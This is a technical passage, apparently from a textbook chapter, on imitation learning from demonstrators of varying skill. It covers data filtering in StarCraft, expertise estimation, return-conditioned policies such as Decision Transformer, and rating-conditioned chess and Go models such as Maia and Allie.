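The house builders' data increased crafting far more, but it was worse preparation for reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, Baker and colleagues got better results on the diamond-pickaxe task by starting from the early-game policy. After reinforcement learning, that policy made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. One possible reason is that the house builders were told to use only wood, dirt, sand and simple tools, so they had little need to look for iron. A policy trained to imitate them may have become less likely to try actions the later task required.

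### StarCraft players by rating

Some games record each player's rating, so a team can filter by skill directly. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players of StarCraft II, a strategy game. They used 971,000 games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, which raised its win rate against a strong built-in opponent from 87% to 96%. Choosing games by their outcome is closely related to giving the policy the outcome as an input.

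However, AlphaStar's cloned agents earned an average rating of 3,699 in online games against people, near the bottom of the first group of players and about 2,500 points below the players in the second. Filtering changes whom the policy imitates, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will play as well as they do. AlphaStar reached the level of top players only after reinforcement learning.

Strict filtering from the start can weaken the policy. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested several filters on a larger set of StarCraft games, counting each player's side of a game as one episode. The table gives the cloned policies' win rates against a built-in opponent.

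| Players' ratings | Episodes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Above 6,000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Above 3,500, then wins above 6,200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Mathieu and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller amount of data. In a separate test, a policy trained on 10% of the episodes did almost as well as one trained on all of them, but policies trained on smaller shares did much worse. The filter at 6,000 keeps only 2.3% of the episodes. Dropping the losses halves the data again, so the fall from 65% to 51% doesn't show that losing games are useful beyond adding data. Each figure comes from a single training run.

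The policies also receive a player rating as an input. During training this is the demonstrator's real rating, and during testing the team sets it to the highest value. The policy in the first row therefore learned from everyone above 3,500 but was set to play like the best of them. Weaker players can still teach a policy how the game works without pulling its play down to their average. The table doesn't show how much the rating input helps, because it compares filters, not policies with and without that input.

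### Estimating expertise without ratings

Many datasets contain no ratings but do record who made each demonstration. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this to estimate skill and learn a policy at the same time. Their method, ILEED, assumes that there is one good policy π*, and that each person follows it some of the time and otherwise acts at random. If there are |A| possible actions, person i's behavior is

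π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|

ρ_i(s) = σ( f(s) · ω_i )

Here ρ_i(s) is the person's expertise in state s, between 0 and 1. The list of numbers ω_i describes the person's skills, and f(s) describes how much each skill matters in that state. The method multiplies the matching entries of ω_i and f(s), adds the products and uses σ to convert the sum to ρ_i(s). Training adjusts π*, f and every ω_i together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every expertise value is fixed at 1, the method is ordinary behavioral cloning.

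In effect, ILEED weights single actions. Differentiating the logarithm of the first formula shows that each recorded action influences π* with its usual strength multiplied by

w = ρ π*(a | s) / ( ρ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / |A| )

An action's weight is the probability that it came from the good policy, π*, and not from random choice. Suppose there are ten possible actions, and π* currently gives one of them a probability of 50%. That action gets a weight of 0.98 if a person with expertise 0.9 took it and 0.56 if a person with expertise 0.2 did. For an action that π* gives only 2%, the corresponding weights are 0.64 and 0.05. Unusual actions by people with low estimated expertise therefore have almost no effect.

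Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on robomimic's Square task, using data from seven combinations of the six operators. ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for BC-RNN. It beat BC-RNN by about 7 percentage points both on the two Worse operators' data and on the two Better operators' data, but the methods tied on the data from all six. If the improvement came mainly from discounting weak operators, ILEED should have done better on the full set too, so some of the improvement may have another source.

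ILEED's expertise estimates seem to track players' skill. The team divided Lichess players rated between 1000 and 2000 into five groups and trained ILEED on their endgames without giving it the ratings. Estimated expertise rose with each group, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, though the top two groups were almost identical.

ILEED can also combine the strengths of different demonstrators. In a simulated test with three tasks in a row, each of three demonstrators had mastered one task and acted almost entirely at random in the others. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 and ILEED scored 0.70. This advantage disappeared as the demonstrators improved. When all three had mastered every task, ILEED scored 0.89 and they scored 0.94.

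ILEED's main weakness is its assumption that poor play is random. Suppose ten people reach the same view in Minecraft and can each take one of ten actions. Nine of them always chop a tree and one always lays planks. The data fits best if chopping is the good policy, the nine are perfect experts and the tenth acts at random, for a total penalty of log 10, or 2.3. Treating the tenth person as the only expert and the other nine as random gives a penalty of 20.7. ILEED would therefore classify as incompetent both a lone house builder among wood collectors and a lone expert who avoids a mistake that the other nine share.

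### Deciding which behavior is good

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows for bad steps that follow a pattern. Its method, LEOS-IL, assumes that all demonstrators draw their steps from the same good policy and the same bad policy, in proportions that differ between people. It trains a classifier to predict who made each step. Suppose Ana takes 90% of her steps from the good policy, Ben takes 10% of his from it, and they recorded the same number of steps. A good step then has a 90% chance of being Ana's, so a step the classifier attributes to Ana is probably good. The method starts with guessed proportions, uses them to score every step, re-estimates each person's proportion from the scores, and repeats.

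The recordings alone can't determine which policy is good, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout would fit them equally well. LEOS-IL therefore has an expert check five steps, though checking one was enough in most of the team's comparisons. If the two patterns were collecting wood and building houses, the expert's answer would select a goal, and the method would treat everyone with the other goal as unskilled.

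LEOS-IL then uses the scores as a reward for reinforcement learning. On a simulated four-legged robot, the resulting policy scored 6,085, compared with 1,342 for cloning and 1,428 for ILEED, but those two methods can't practice in the environment as LEOS-IL does. GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, scored 5,660 even when trained only on the good steps. The six demonstrators were also simulated, with steps drawn from a fully trained policy and an early version of it, so the data fitted the method's assumption exactly. The researchers also matched one setting to the true share of good steps, which nobody would know for human recordings.

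Other methods score whole demonstrations. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) introduces DemInf, which is based on the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

The mutual information between states and actions is H(A) − H(A | S), where H(A) is the entropy of the actions overall and H(A | S) is the entropy that remains once the state is known. A demonstration adds to it if its actions are varied but predictable from the state. Scoring on consistency alone would give the highest score to a demonstration that holds the robot arm still, even though its mutual information is zero because the actions never vary. The paper compares its scores with human experts' ratings of the same demonstrations, on simulated robots and on real ones with one or two arms.

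*CUPID* (2025) scores a demonstration by its effect on the trained policy. It uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. After the policy has attempted the task several times, a demonstration gets a high score if giving it more weight is expected to improve performance. A slow or unusual demonstration can therefore be kept if it helps. However, someone has to run the policy and measure its success. The scores also apply only to the task measured, so a good demonstration of house building could score badly if the test counts logs collected.

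### What strict selection costs

Filtering out weaker demonstrators discards data, and even weak demonstrations, such as those of the inexperienced robot operators, are often worth keeping. It also removes situations in which something has gone wrong. Players rated above 6,000 seldom get into the kinds of trouble that a 3,700-rated player does, so their games contain few examples of getting out of it. A policy that imitates them imperfectly will still get into such trouble. This may partly explain why strict filtering did so badly in StarCraft and why training on everyone before specializing did better, but the experiments don't separate the effect of missing these situations from the effect of having less data.

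Selection can also remove a style or a goal when it judges quality by how well demonstrations agree. Sagheb and Losey (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* that one earlier method favors the most common behavior, which fails if most of the data is poor, and that another treats variable actions as a sign of low quality. Their method keeps every demonstration but lets training replace each action with another within a distance Δ, so that the policy becomes simpler and more consistent. They recommend a small Δ for experts and a larger one for novices.

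This method can correct a slip of the hand, but it assumes that all the demonstrators are trying to convey the same policy. Suppose one person passes a cup with its handle turned slightly left for a left-handed colleague, and another turns it slightly right for a right-handed one. If both angles are within Δ of a single angle, the method can replace them with that angle, even though each person turned the handle on purpose.

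## Conditioning on return

A team can keep weak demonstrations instead of filtering them out, and tell the policy how well each demonstration turned out. During training, the policy receives an extra input, the return, which is the total reward or score the recorded player went on to earn. When the policy plays by itself, the user sets this input to a high value. Conditioning means giving a policy an extra input that selects part of what it has learned.

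For one recorded episode with return g, the loss is

L(θ) = −[ log π_θ(a_1 | s_1, g) + … + log π_θ(a_T | s_T, g) ]

Conditioning on return is behavioral cloning with one more input, the return. Each episode, whether it earned 3 points or 300, teaches the policy how to act when asked for that score. In most versions the input is the return still to come, so if the user asks for 100 points and the policy has collected 40, the input drops to 60.

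### Whose actions a high request selects

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive what such a policy imitates, given unlimited data and a perfect fit. Let π(a | s) be the ordinary clone. Of the recorded episodes in which a player took action a in state s, let P(g | s, a) be the share that earned return g. P(g | s) is the same share for all actions together. Bayes' rule gives

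π(a | s, g) = π(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Suppose 20% of players enter a cave. Of those players, 10% reach 100 points, compared with 4% of all players. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 points then enters the cave with probability 20% × 10%/4% = 50%.

Requesting a return g also changes the demonstrators' weights. Person i's weight w_i(s) in the per-step mixture is multiplied by P_i(g | s) / P(g | s), the rate at which that person earned g from state s divided by the rate for all demonstrators combined. The result is still a mixture, as it is after filtering.

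Conditioning on return selects episodes by their outcome, regardless of who played them. Suppose novices recorded 90 games and won 10% of them, while experts recorded 10 games and won 60%. A policy conditioned on winning imitates nine novice wins and six expert wins, so most of its examples still come from novices. These include the novices' lucky wins, with any blunders that went unpunished, but exclude the experts' four losses, however well the experts played.

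### A safe choice and a gamble

Selecting by outcome fails when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Half of the players choose each. If the user asks for 10, the formula gives the gamble a probability of

0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1

Conditioned on a return of 10, the policy always gambles and earns 1 on average, while the ordinary clone earns 3. The conditioned policy would always gamble even if only one player in a thousand had gambled, as long as somebody won, because every payoff of 10 came from a gamble. Conditioning on a return of 0 produces the same policy, because only gamblers earned 0.

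### From upside-down reinforcement learning to Decision Transformer

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed the approach as a reversal of ordinary reinforcement learning. Standard methods often predict the reward an action will bring, whereas this approach takes the reward as an input and predicts the action.

In a companion paper, *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned this into a working algorithm. Each command specifies a return and a number of steps in which to earn it. The agent starts with random play, trains on its best episodes so far, and then plays new episodes under commands for returns at or somewhat above the average of those best episodes. In a simulated lunar-landing game, requested and obtained returns correlated at about 0.98. Networks that took the command as just another input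 trained unreliably, so the team used designs that give the command a stronger influence on the output.

*Decision Transformer*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), applied the idea to fixed collections of recorded play. It trains a transformer on sequences of the form

return to come, state, action, return to come, state, action, …

and uses the most recent 30 or so steps to predict the next action. On eight sets of simulated control data, where an expert policy scores 100, it averaged 56.1. Ordinary cloning scored 39.5, but cloning only the 10% of the data with the highest returns scored 56.7. With plenty of data, conditioning on return thus did no better than a well-chosen filter.

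Decision Transformer did much better when data was scarce. Chen and colleagues also trained on 1% of the recorded play of an agent learning Atari video games. They scaled scores so that a professional player gets 100. In Pong, Decision Transformer scored 106, while cloning all the data scored 85 and cloning the top 10% scored only 2.5. As in StarCraft, strict filtering apparently left too little data to learn from.

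The policy also relied on memory. Its Pong score fell from 106 to 2.5 when it received only the current step. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the transformer identify which policy produced the actions, which is the inference over demonstrators described earlier. Missing information about the ball's motion is not the obvious explanation, because the current step already included several frames.

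### Multi-Game Decision Transformer

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one model on 41 Atari games at once. The data ranges from beginner to expert play, all of it generated by reinforcement-learning agents rather than people. For each game, it comes from two training runs, with a million steps of play from each of 50 stages in the agent's training.

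A user would find it hard to name a good return for every game and moment, so the model predicts the return itself. It learns how likely each return R is from the current situation, and then samples a return with probability proportional to

P(R | history) × exp( 10 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) )

where R_low and R_high are the ends of the range. This favors returns that are high but still plausible. The model then predicts an action for the sampled return.

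The model scored 126% of human level, averaged over the middle half of the games, while its training data averaged 101%. It beat a clone trained on the same data in 31 of the 41 games. The clone improved when it was trained only on the top 10% of episodes, but a return-conditioned model trained on all the episodes still did better. These results come from a single training run.

Sampling plausible returns doesn't solve the gambling problem. In the example above, with 0 and 10 as the ends of the range, the sampling rule multiplies the weight of a return of 10 by about 148 relative to a return of 5, so the policy would still gamble 94% of the time. This weakness doesn't show in Atari games because they involve little chance, and a sequence of actions that scored well once will usually score well again.

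The sampling rule also assumes that the probability of expert play rises with return in the same way in every game. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) instead estimates this probability for each game, as the share of episodes at each return that are labeled expert. In the game Amidar, the estimated curve had a different shape from the one Lee and colleagues assumed. Other successors condition on more than return. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists models that use future states or example trajectories, and concludes that the choice of conditioning information is central to how well such policies generalize.

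### Near-determinism and coverage

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the policy's average return can fall short of the request. Suppose an episode has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Let α be the smallest share of recorded episodes from any starting state that earned the requested return. Let ε be the largest chance, at any step, that the world departs from its usual response to an action. If the request falls by each reward received, then

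requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

In a deterministic world ε is zero, so the policy achieves the return the user requests, provided that some recorded episodes earned it. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε rises. If episodes last 100 steps and one in 100 earned the requested return, the bound is informative only when surprises happen on fewer than about one step in 10,000. A particular policy may do better than this worst case.

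Asking for a lower return doesn't always help. In another of their examples, the only possible returns are 0 for a loss and 1 for a win. Suppose 10% of players choose an action that wins 90% of the time, and the other 90% choose one that wins 10% of the time. Each group supplies half of the wins, so a policy asked to win picks the better action only half the time. It wins 50% of its games, which is well above the players' 18% but below the 90% it would win by always choosing the better action.

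Even in a game with no randomness, the recordings may contain too few high-scoring episodes to learn from. If the top score requires ten correct choices in a row, and players make each one 10% of the time, only one episode in ten billion earns it. Value-based reinforcement learning estimates the reward that follows each choice and works backward, so it needs only examples of the separate choices. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with recordings of a random walk around a goal surrounded by a penalty zone. Nearly every walk that reached the goal lost more points in the penalty zone than it gained at the goal, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return.

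A policy conditioned on return can also fail to combine parts of different episodes. Suppose some players start on the surface and reach the mine but always leave without diamonds, while others start in the mine and always find them. No recorded episode leads from the surface to diamonds, so if the policy starts on the surface and is asked for diamonds, it has no matching example in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this inability to stitch trajectories together the central limitation of Decision Transformers.

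The method works well on some human data. Trained on only 25 human demonstrations of a simulated pen-handling task, Decision Transformer outperformed both value-based methods that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried. They attribute this to demonstrations that were good but not optimal, and that covered too few situations for value-based learning to be stable.

### Separating choices from luck

*You Can't Count on Luck*, by Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), argues that return conditioning can reliably achieve only outcomes that carry no information about chance. Every gamble succeeded in the episodes with a return of 10, so the policy learns to act as if gambles always succeed, and more data can't correct this. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, a return-conditioned policy won about 60% of games whether it was trained on 5% or all of the five million recorded steps.

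Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average:

1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. Its training penalizes clusters that help a second network predict how the world will respond, so the clusters reflect what the player did and not how lucky the player was.
2. Each episode is relabeled with the average return of its cluster.
3. The policy trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

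In the gamble, one cluster would contain the safe choices, with an average return of 5, and the other would contain the gambles, with an average return of 1. Requesting a return of 5 then always produces the safe choice. ESPER won about 80% of games of 2048, but Paster and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a fairly good model of how the world responds.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that two very different ways of playing can have the same average return, in which case ESPER's policy blends them. For example, it would blend a house builder and a farmer who average the same score. Their method conditions on a learned code for the player's future behavior instead of a score. Training removes from the code any information about rewards or events that the past and the current action don't already determine. To act, the system samples many codes,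 estimates the average return each leads to, and uses the one with the highest estimate. Builders and farmers can then have separate codes. The method still can't combine parts of different episodes.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that imitating only successful episodes never lowers the success rate, if the fit is exact. Suppose action a succeeds with probability Q(a), and the demonstrators' average success rate is V. The new policy multiplies the demonstrators' probability of each action by Q(a)/V. The average of Q(a) under the new policy is therefore the demonstrators' average of Q(a)² divided by V. This is at least V because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average.

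This seems to contradict *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022), which shows that imitation conditioned on outcomes doesn't necessarily improve a policy. Russo attributes the failures to defining "success" as something other than the real objective. For example, a payoff of exactly 10 is a poor definition of success if the aim is a high average payoff. To match that aim, each episode can count as a success with probability proportional to its return, which amounts to weighting episodes by their returns. The table compares the options for the gamble.

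| What the policy imitates | Chooses the safe action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 50% | 3.0 |
| Episodes that paid 10 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Episodes weighted by payoff | 83% | 4.3 |
| Episodes that paid at least 5 | 91% | 4.6 |
| Episodes in the cluster that averages 5 | 100% | 5.0 |

A threshold of 5 works better than weighting by payoff because it separates the two actions more sharply, but any threshold above 5 selects only gamblers. Russo finds the same pattern in a larger example with 99 volatile options and one reliable one, where moderately high thresholds help but very high ones select the volatile options.

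The drawback of Russo's guarantee is that the policy hardly changes when no single action matters much. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating successes raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. Most keypresses in an hour of Minecraft probably affect the result even less, though many small improvements can add up. The guarantee also requires the policy to receive the full history when several policies produced the data, as in any collection from many people. Otherwise, the policy may mix different people's successful approaches into a session that fails.

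### Asking for more than anyone achieved

If nobody earned the requested return from a state, P(g | s) is zero and the formula is undefined, as it is for an ordinary clone in a state that nobody recorded. Requesting more than the best recorded episode earned sometimes raises the score, as Chen and colleagues found with Decision Transformer in the Atari game Seaquest. But a network may also respond to an unfamiliar return with actions that no demonstrator would take.

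A request can also become impossible during play. If a policy is conditioned on a return of 10 and takes a risky action that earns nothing, the request is still 10, with one fewer chance to reach it. Penalties make the problem worse because subtracting a negative reward raises the request. Srivastava and colleagues saw this in the lunar-landing game and capped the request at an estimate of the highest achievable return.

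*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) changes training to handle requests for very high returns. It takes an episode with a high return, raises the return input above the best in the data, and penalizes the policy for moving away from the recorded actions. A request for an excessive return then produces roughly the behavior in the best episodes. This keeps the policy close to demonstrated behavior, but the best episodes may still be the luckiest ones.

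### Video without a score

Conditioning on return requires returns, which internet video seldom includes. For Minecraft, someone would have to choose a score, and that choice also selects a goal. The score would measure skill only among people who were trying to earn it. If the score were the number of logs collected, a novice wood collector with 200 logs would rank above an expert builder who needed only 40. Conditioning on a high return would then select people who wanted wood, and conditioning on a low one would mix poor collectors with good builders. Scoring by speed would favor speedrunners over people who like to explore.

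Luck is also harder to separate from skill on video. A Minecraft player who digs in an arbitrary direction and finds diamonds looks like one who knew where to dig. A policy conditioned on finding diamonds would learn to copy both players.

Recent robotics work replaces the score with a judgment of success. Russo cites a 2025 system that uses success detectors to filter robots' autonomous attempts. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) also uses failures. It trains one model to predict both future video and actions, and adds a success or failure label to the task description. Successful attempts train both predictions, but failed attempts train only video prediction, so the model can learn what follows a mistake without learning to make it. Both approaches judge attempts at a known task, but a web video isn't labeled with the player's task, and the player may have changed tasks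 several times.

Progress is another possible substitute. One could train a network to estimate the time left until a task is finished, and treat a falling estimate as reward. This is reasonable for robot demonstrations that end when the task is done, but a Minecraft video may end because the player stopped for an unrelated reason. A careful expert may also appear to make less progress than a hasty novice.

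Schmidhuber's proposal includes a way to learn from video without any reward. People first film themselves imitating what a robot already does, and the robot learns to map each video to its own matching behavior. They then film something new, and the robot tries to reproduce it. STEVE-1, the Minecraft policy that takes a later moment of a recording as its goal, also needs no reward. Both methods let a user specify what to do, but not how well to do it. A policy given a picture of a finished house may imitate anyone who built a similar one, including people who took three times as long as they needed.

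## Conditioning on skill rating in chess

Online chess has a score that separates skill from luck and from differences in goals, which Minecraft videos lack. Nearly every player is trying to win, and the site rates each player's skill from the results of many games. A policy can take this rating as an extra input, so a user can ask for the play of someone rated 1500. Unlike conditioning on winning, conditioning on rating uses all of a player's games, including losses.

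Chess also offers huge amounts of data. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that people played over a billion games online in 2019, with records of every position, every move and the time spent on it. The shared aim weakens in the fastest games, where players often care more about the clock than about finding good moves, so the researchers left those games out.

### What a rating means

In the Elo system, the standard way to rate chess players, a player rated R has an expected score against an opponent rated R_opp of

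E = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((R_opp − R)/400) )

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With equal ratings, E is 0.5. With a 200-point advantage it is 0.76, so the stronger player takes about three quarters of the points.

After each game, the player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K sets the size of the change. With K = 20, a 1500-rated player gains 15 points for beating someone rated 1700 but only 5 for beating someone rated 1300. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo that changes a rating faster when there is little evidence about the player. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected their data, the average Lichess rating was 1525. About 5% of players were below 1000 and 10% were above 2000.

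Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2* that some Lichess players are 2,600 rating points apart. By the rating formula, the odds would be about three million to one in the stronger player's favor.

### Maia: one network per band

The usual way to make a computer play like a weaker person is to weaken a strong chess program. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this with 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to looking a certain number of moves ahead. The versions matched the person's move in 33% to 41% of positions, and every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. A weakened program may lose as often as an 1100-rated player but makes different mistakes.

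Maia learns from human games, with a separate network for each of nine rating bands. This amounts to filtering the data by rating, but each band had enough games to avoid the data shortage that hurt strict filtering in StarCraft.

The researchers tested every network on about 500,000 positions from each band. They skipped each player's first five moves because many people play openings from memory. They also skipped moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. Each network was most accurate close to its own band, usually slightly above it. Maia 1100 did best on players in the 1200s (50.8%), Maia 1500 on the 1700s (52.2%) and Maia 1900 on the 1900s (52.9%). The upward shift may have the same cause as the bots' tendency to outplay the people they learned from.

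The rating matters less than one might expect. Even the worst pairing, Maia 1900 predicting players rated in the 1100s, was right 46% of the time. Players at every level would make many of the same moves, such as recapturing after losing a piece.

### Maia-2: both players' ratings as inputs

Each of the nine networks has to learn chess separately, and nothing keeps their predictions consistent. In a given position, the 1300 and 1500 networks may predict the right move while the 1400 network predicts a blunder. Maia-2 replaces them with one network that receives the ratings of the player to move and the opponent.

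It sorts ratings into 100-point categories from 1000 to 2000, plus one category for everyone below and one for everyone above. Each category has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which the network learns during training. The ratings then affect how the network combines what it detects on the board:

1. The network converts the board into a stack of feature maps. Each is an eight-by-eight grid that marks where some learned pattern occurs.
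2. For each map i, it computes two lists of numbers, a query q_i and a key k_i.
3. It adds the ratings to the query: q_i* = q_i + W(e_a, e_o). Here e_a and e_o are the embeddings of the player to move and the opponent, and W is a learned conversion.
4. It updates map i with information from every map j, weighted in proportion to exp( q_i* · k_j / √d ), where d is the length of the lists.

Tang and colleagues call this skill-aware attention. The board and its feature maps are the same for every player, but the ratings change which maps have the most influence. For example, a map that marks pieces open to a double attack could count for more at 1900 than at 1100.

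Averaged over weaker, middle and strong players, Maia-2 predicted 53.25% of moves, compared with 48.82% for Maia 1100 and 51.32% for Maia 1900. This comparison somewhat overstates Maia-2's advantage, because each older network is also tested on players far from its own rating band. Choosing the best of the three tested Maia networks for each group gives 52.4%, which reduces the gain to 0.8 points. Part of that gain comes from additional games, since a version of Maia-2 trained only on the data available to the original Maia scored 52.74%.

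The improvement in consistency is much larger. Tang and colleagues call a position monotonic if the predicted probability of the correct move rises with every step up in rating. With the separate Maia networks, 1% of positions were monotonic, compared with 27% for Maia-2. Training doesn't force this pattern, and the other 73% aren't necessarily errors. For example, a club player who has learned a standard plan may fall into a trap that a beginner avoids by accident.

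Maia-2 also lets researchers change one player's rating and leave everything else the same, which is impossible with real players. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

### Allie and Maia-3: a continuous scale

Categories treat a 2050-rated player and a 2600-rated one as the same. A separate embedding for every possible rating would fix that but leave very few games for each. Allie, the network that Zhang and colleagues tested against people on Lichess, learns only two embeddings, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000. It represents a rating k as a blend of them:

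e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k)/2500

The input for a rating of 1500 is therefore a blend of 60% weak and 40% strong. The later layers of the network can respond to this blend in any way the data supports, so the moves the network produces for a 1500-rated player need not be a blend of a beginner's and a grandmaster's.

Allie receives the whole game so far as a sequence of moves, much as a language model receives a sentence. The team trained it on 91 million fast games, selected so that each rating level had roughly the same number. It also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. In test games it would have resigned in 86% of the positions where the person did, and in 0.1% of the others.

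Without search, Allie's rating input worked well up to about 2100. Against players above 2400, however, Allie scored only 11.1%, a deficit of about 360 points by the Elo formula. Adding search guided by the predicted thinking times reduced the average mismatch across all levels from 127 rating points to 49. Search raised the share of human moves that Allie predicted correctly only from 55.7% to 55.9%, with the gain appearing at ratings of 2300 and above.

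Monroe and colleagues use the same kind of blend in Maia-3, with endpoints at 0 and 5000. The network processes each of the 64 squares separately and learns how they relate in the current position, for example along a bishop's diagonal. The table compares the models on the same 884,049 positions from fast games.

| Model | How ratings enter | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Separate network for the nearest band | 51.6% |
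| Maia-2 | A category for each player | 52.0% |
| Allie | Blend of two embeddings | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | Blend of two embeddings | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Blend of two embeddings | 57.1% |

The table doesn't show that blending is better than using categories, because the models also differ in size, design and training data. Both Allie and Maia-3 receive earlier moves or positions, which help prediction. Maia-2 is at a further disadvantage because it trained on slower games than those in the test.

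### Rank and era in Go

Go players have ranks instead of a single rating number. The ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan for stronger players. In 2024 the open-source Go program KataGo added a network that predicts human moves at a chosen rank. According to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, the network can also imitate professional play from a chosen year, as far back as 1800. Choosing a year selects players by era rather than by rank, which separates the leading professionals of 1850 from those of 2020, who had learned different openings.

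KataGo's release notes show how an early version of the network changed its predictions for one position depending on player rank. At 20 kyu, it predicted moves that follow the opponent's last stone. At 1 dan, it predicted moves that make good local shape, and at 9 dan, a precise attack on a weak point, which analysis confirmed was one of the best moves on the board.

KataGo's documentation, *Analysis Engine*, describes the output as a prediction of how "random human players" of the given rank might play. For the closest imitation, it recommends sampling from the learned probabilities without searching ahead, because even a little search would solve tactical problems that weaker players miss. But like Allie, the network becomes too weak without search at high dan ranks.

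In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) reports that a Go network predicted between 52.1% and 55.5% of the moves made by strong amateurs and professionals. This accuracy is similar to that of the chess models, even though a Go player usually has many more legal moves to choose from.

### Who is "a 1500 player"?

The phrase "random human players" is a good description of what all these policies learn. Setting the rating to 1500 removes most of the influence of players rated 1100 or 1900, but the mixture still includes everyone rated about 1500.

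Suppose Tara and Eli are both rated 1500, but Tara is good at tactics and Eli is good at endgames. The data contains the same number of moves from each player in each kind of position. Each position has one right move, and the players' mistakes are scattered over many other moves. The table shows how often Tara, Eli, and a memoryless policy conditioned on a rating of 1500 play the right move.

| | Tactical positions | Endgames |
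|---|---|---|
| Tara | 80% | 40% |
| Eli | 40% | 80% |
| Policy, sampled at temperature 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Policy, always taking its top choice | 100% | 100% |

The sampled policy plays at the right overall level but has no particular strengths or weaknesses. The policy that always takes its top choice combines Tara's tactics with Eli's endgames and avoids both players' lapses, so it plays above the 1500 level.

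A policy with memory can use earlier moves in a game to infer which of the two players is playing. Tara is twice as likely as the other player to find the right move in a tactical position, so after five right moves the odds are 32 to 1 that she is playing. The policy would then find the right move in only 41% of endgames, much as Tara does, while a policy without memory, such as Maia-2, would still find it in 60%.

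The mixture may also shift during a game. If Tara's games usually end in a tactical fight before the endgame, most recorded endgames at 1500 come from players like Eli. If three quarters come from players like him, the policy would find the right move in 70% of endgames, so it would play endgames better than the two players do on average.

Players with similar ratings still differ in how they play. Carlson added a short list of numbers for each player to a model built on Maia-3, which already received the ratings. This reduced the average prediction loss by 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250 and by 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Some of the gain could reflect small differences in strength that the rating misses, but a test for this found little information about ratings in the players' numbers. These modest gains suggest that weaker players differ from one another in more ways than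 strong players do.

A rating band can also include players whose skill doesn't match it. Lichess gives new players a rating of 1500, so a beginner and a master can both have that rating for their first few games. KataGo's documentation warns of wrongly recorded ranks, players who deliberately keep a low rank, and players who cheat with AI.

### Why accuracy stays far below 100%

No model can come close to predicting 100% of human moves, because people aren't consistent enough, so 57% accuracy is closer to the best possible than it may seem. Tang and colleagues point out that even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. If 1500-rated players choose among three moves 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a perfect model of those players would predict the most common move and be right half the time. The highest possible accuracy is the most common move's share, averaged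 over all positions.

Nobody knows that average, because most positions after the opening occur only once. Monroe and colleagues estimate where predictions can still improve by separating uncertainty caused by players' inconsistency from uncertainty that a better model could remove. At low and middle ratings, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%, and larger networks help little. Strong play is more consistent than weak play but harder to work out, and larger networks improve predictions of it several times as much.

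Accuracy also ignores everything except the model's top choice. In the example with three moves, a policy that reproduces the 50/30/20 split has the same accuracy as one that always plays the first move. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cloning loss, distinguishes them. It is 2.8 for the first policy, about the same as for a choice among three equally likely moves, and infinite for the second. Maia-2 had a perplexity of 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best of the older networks.

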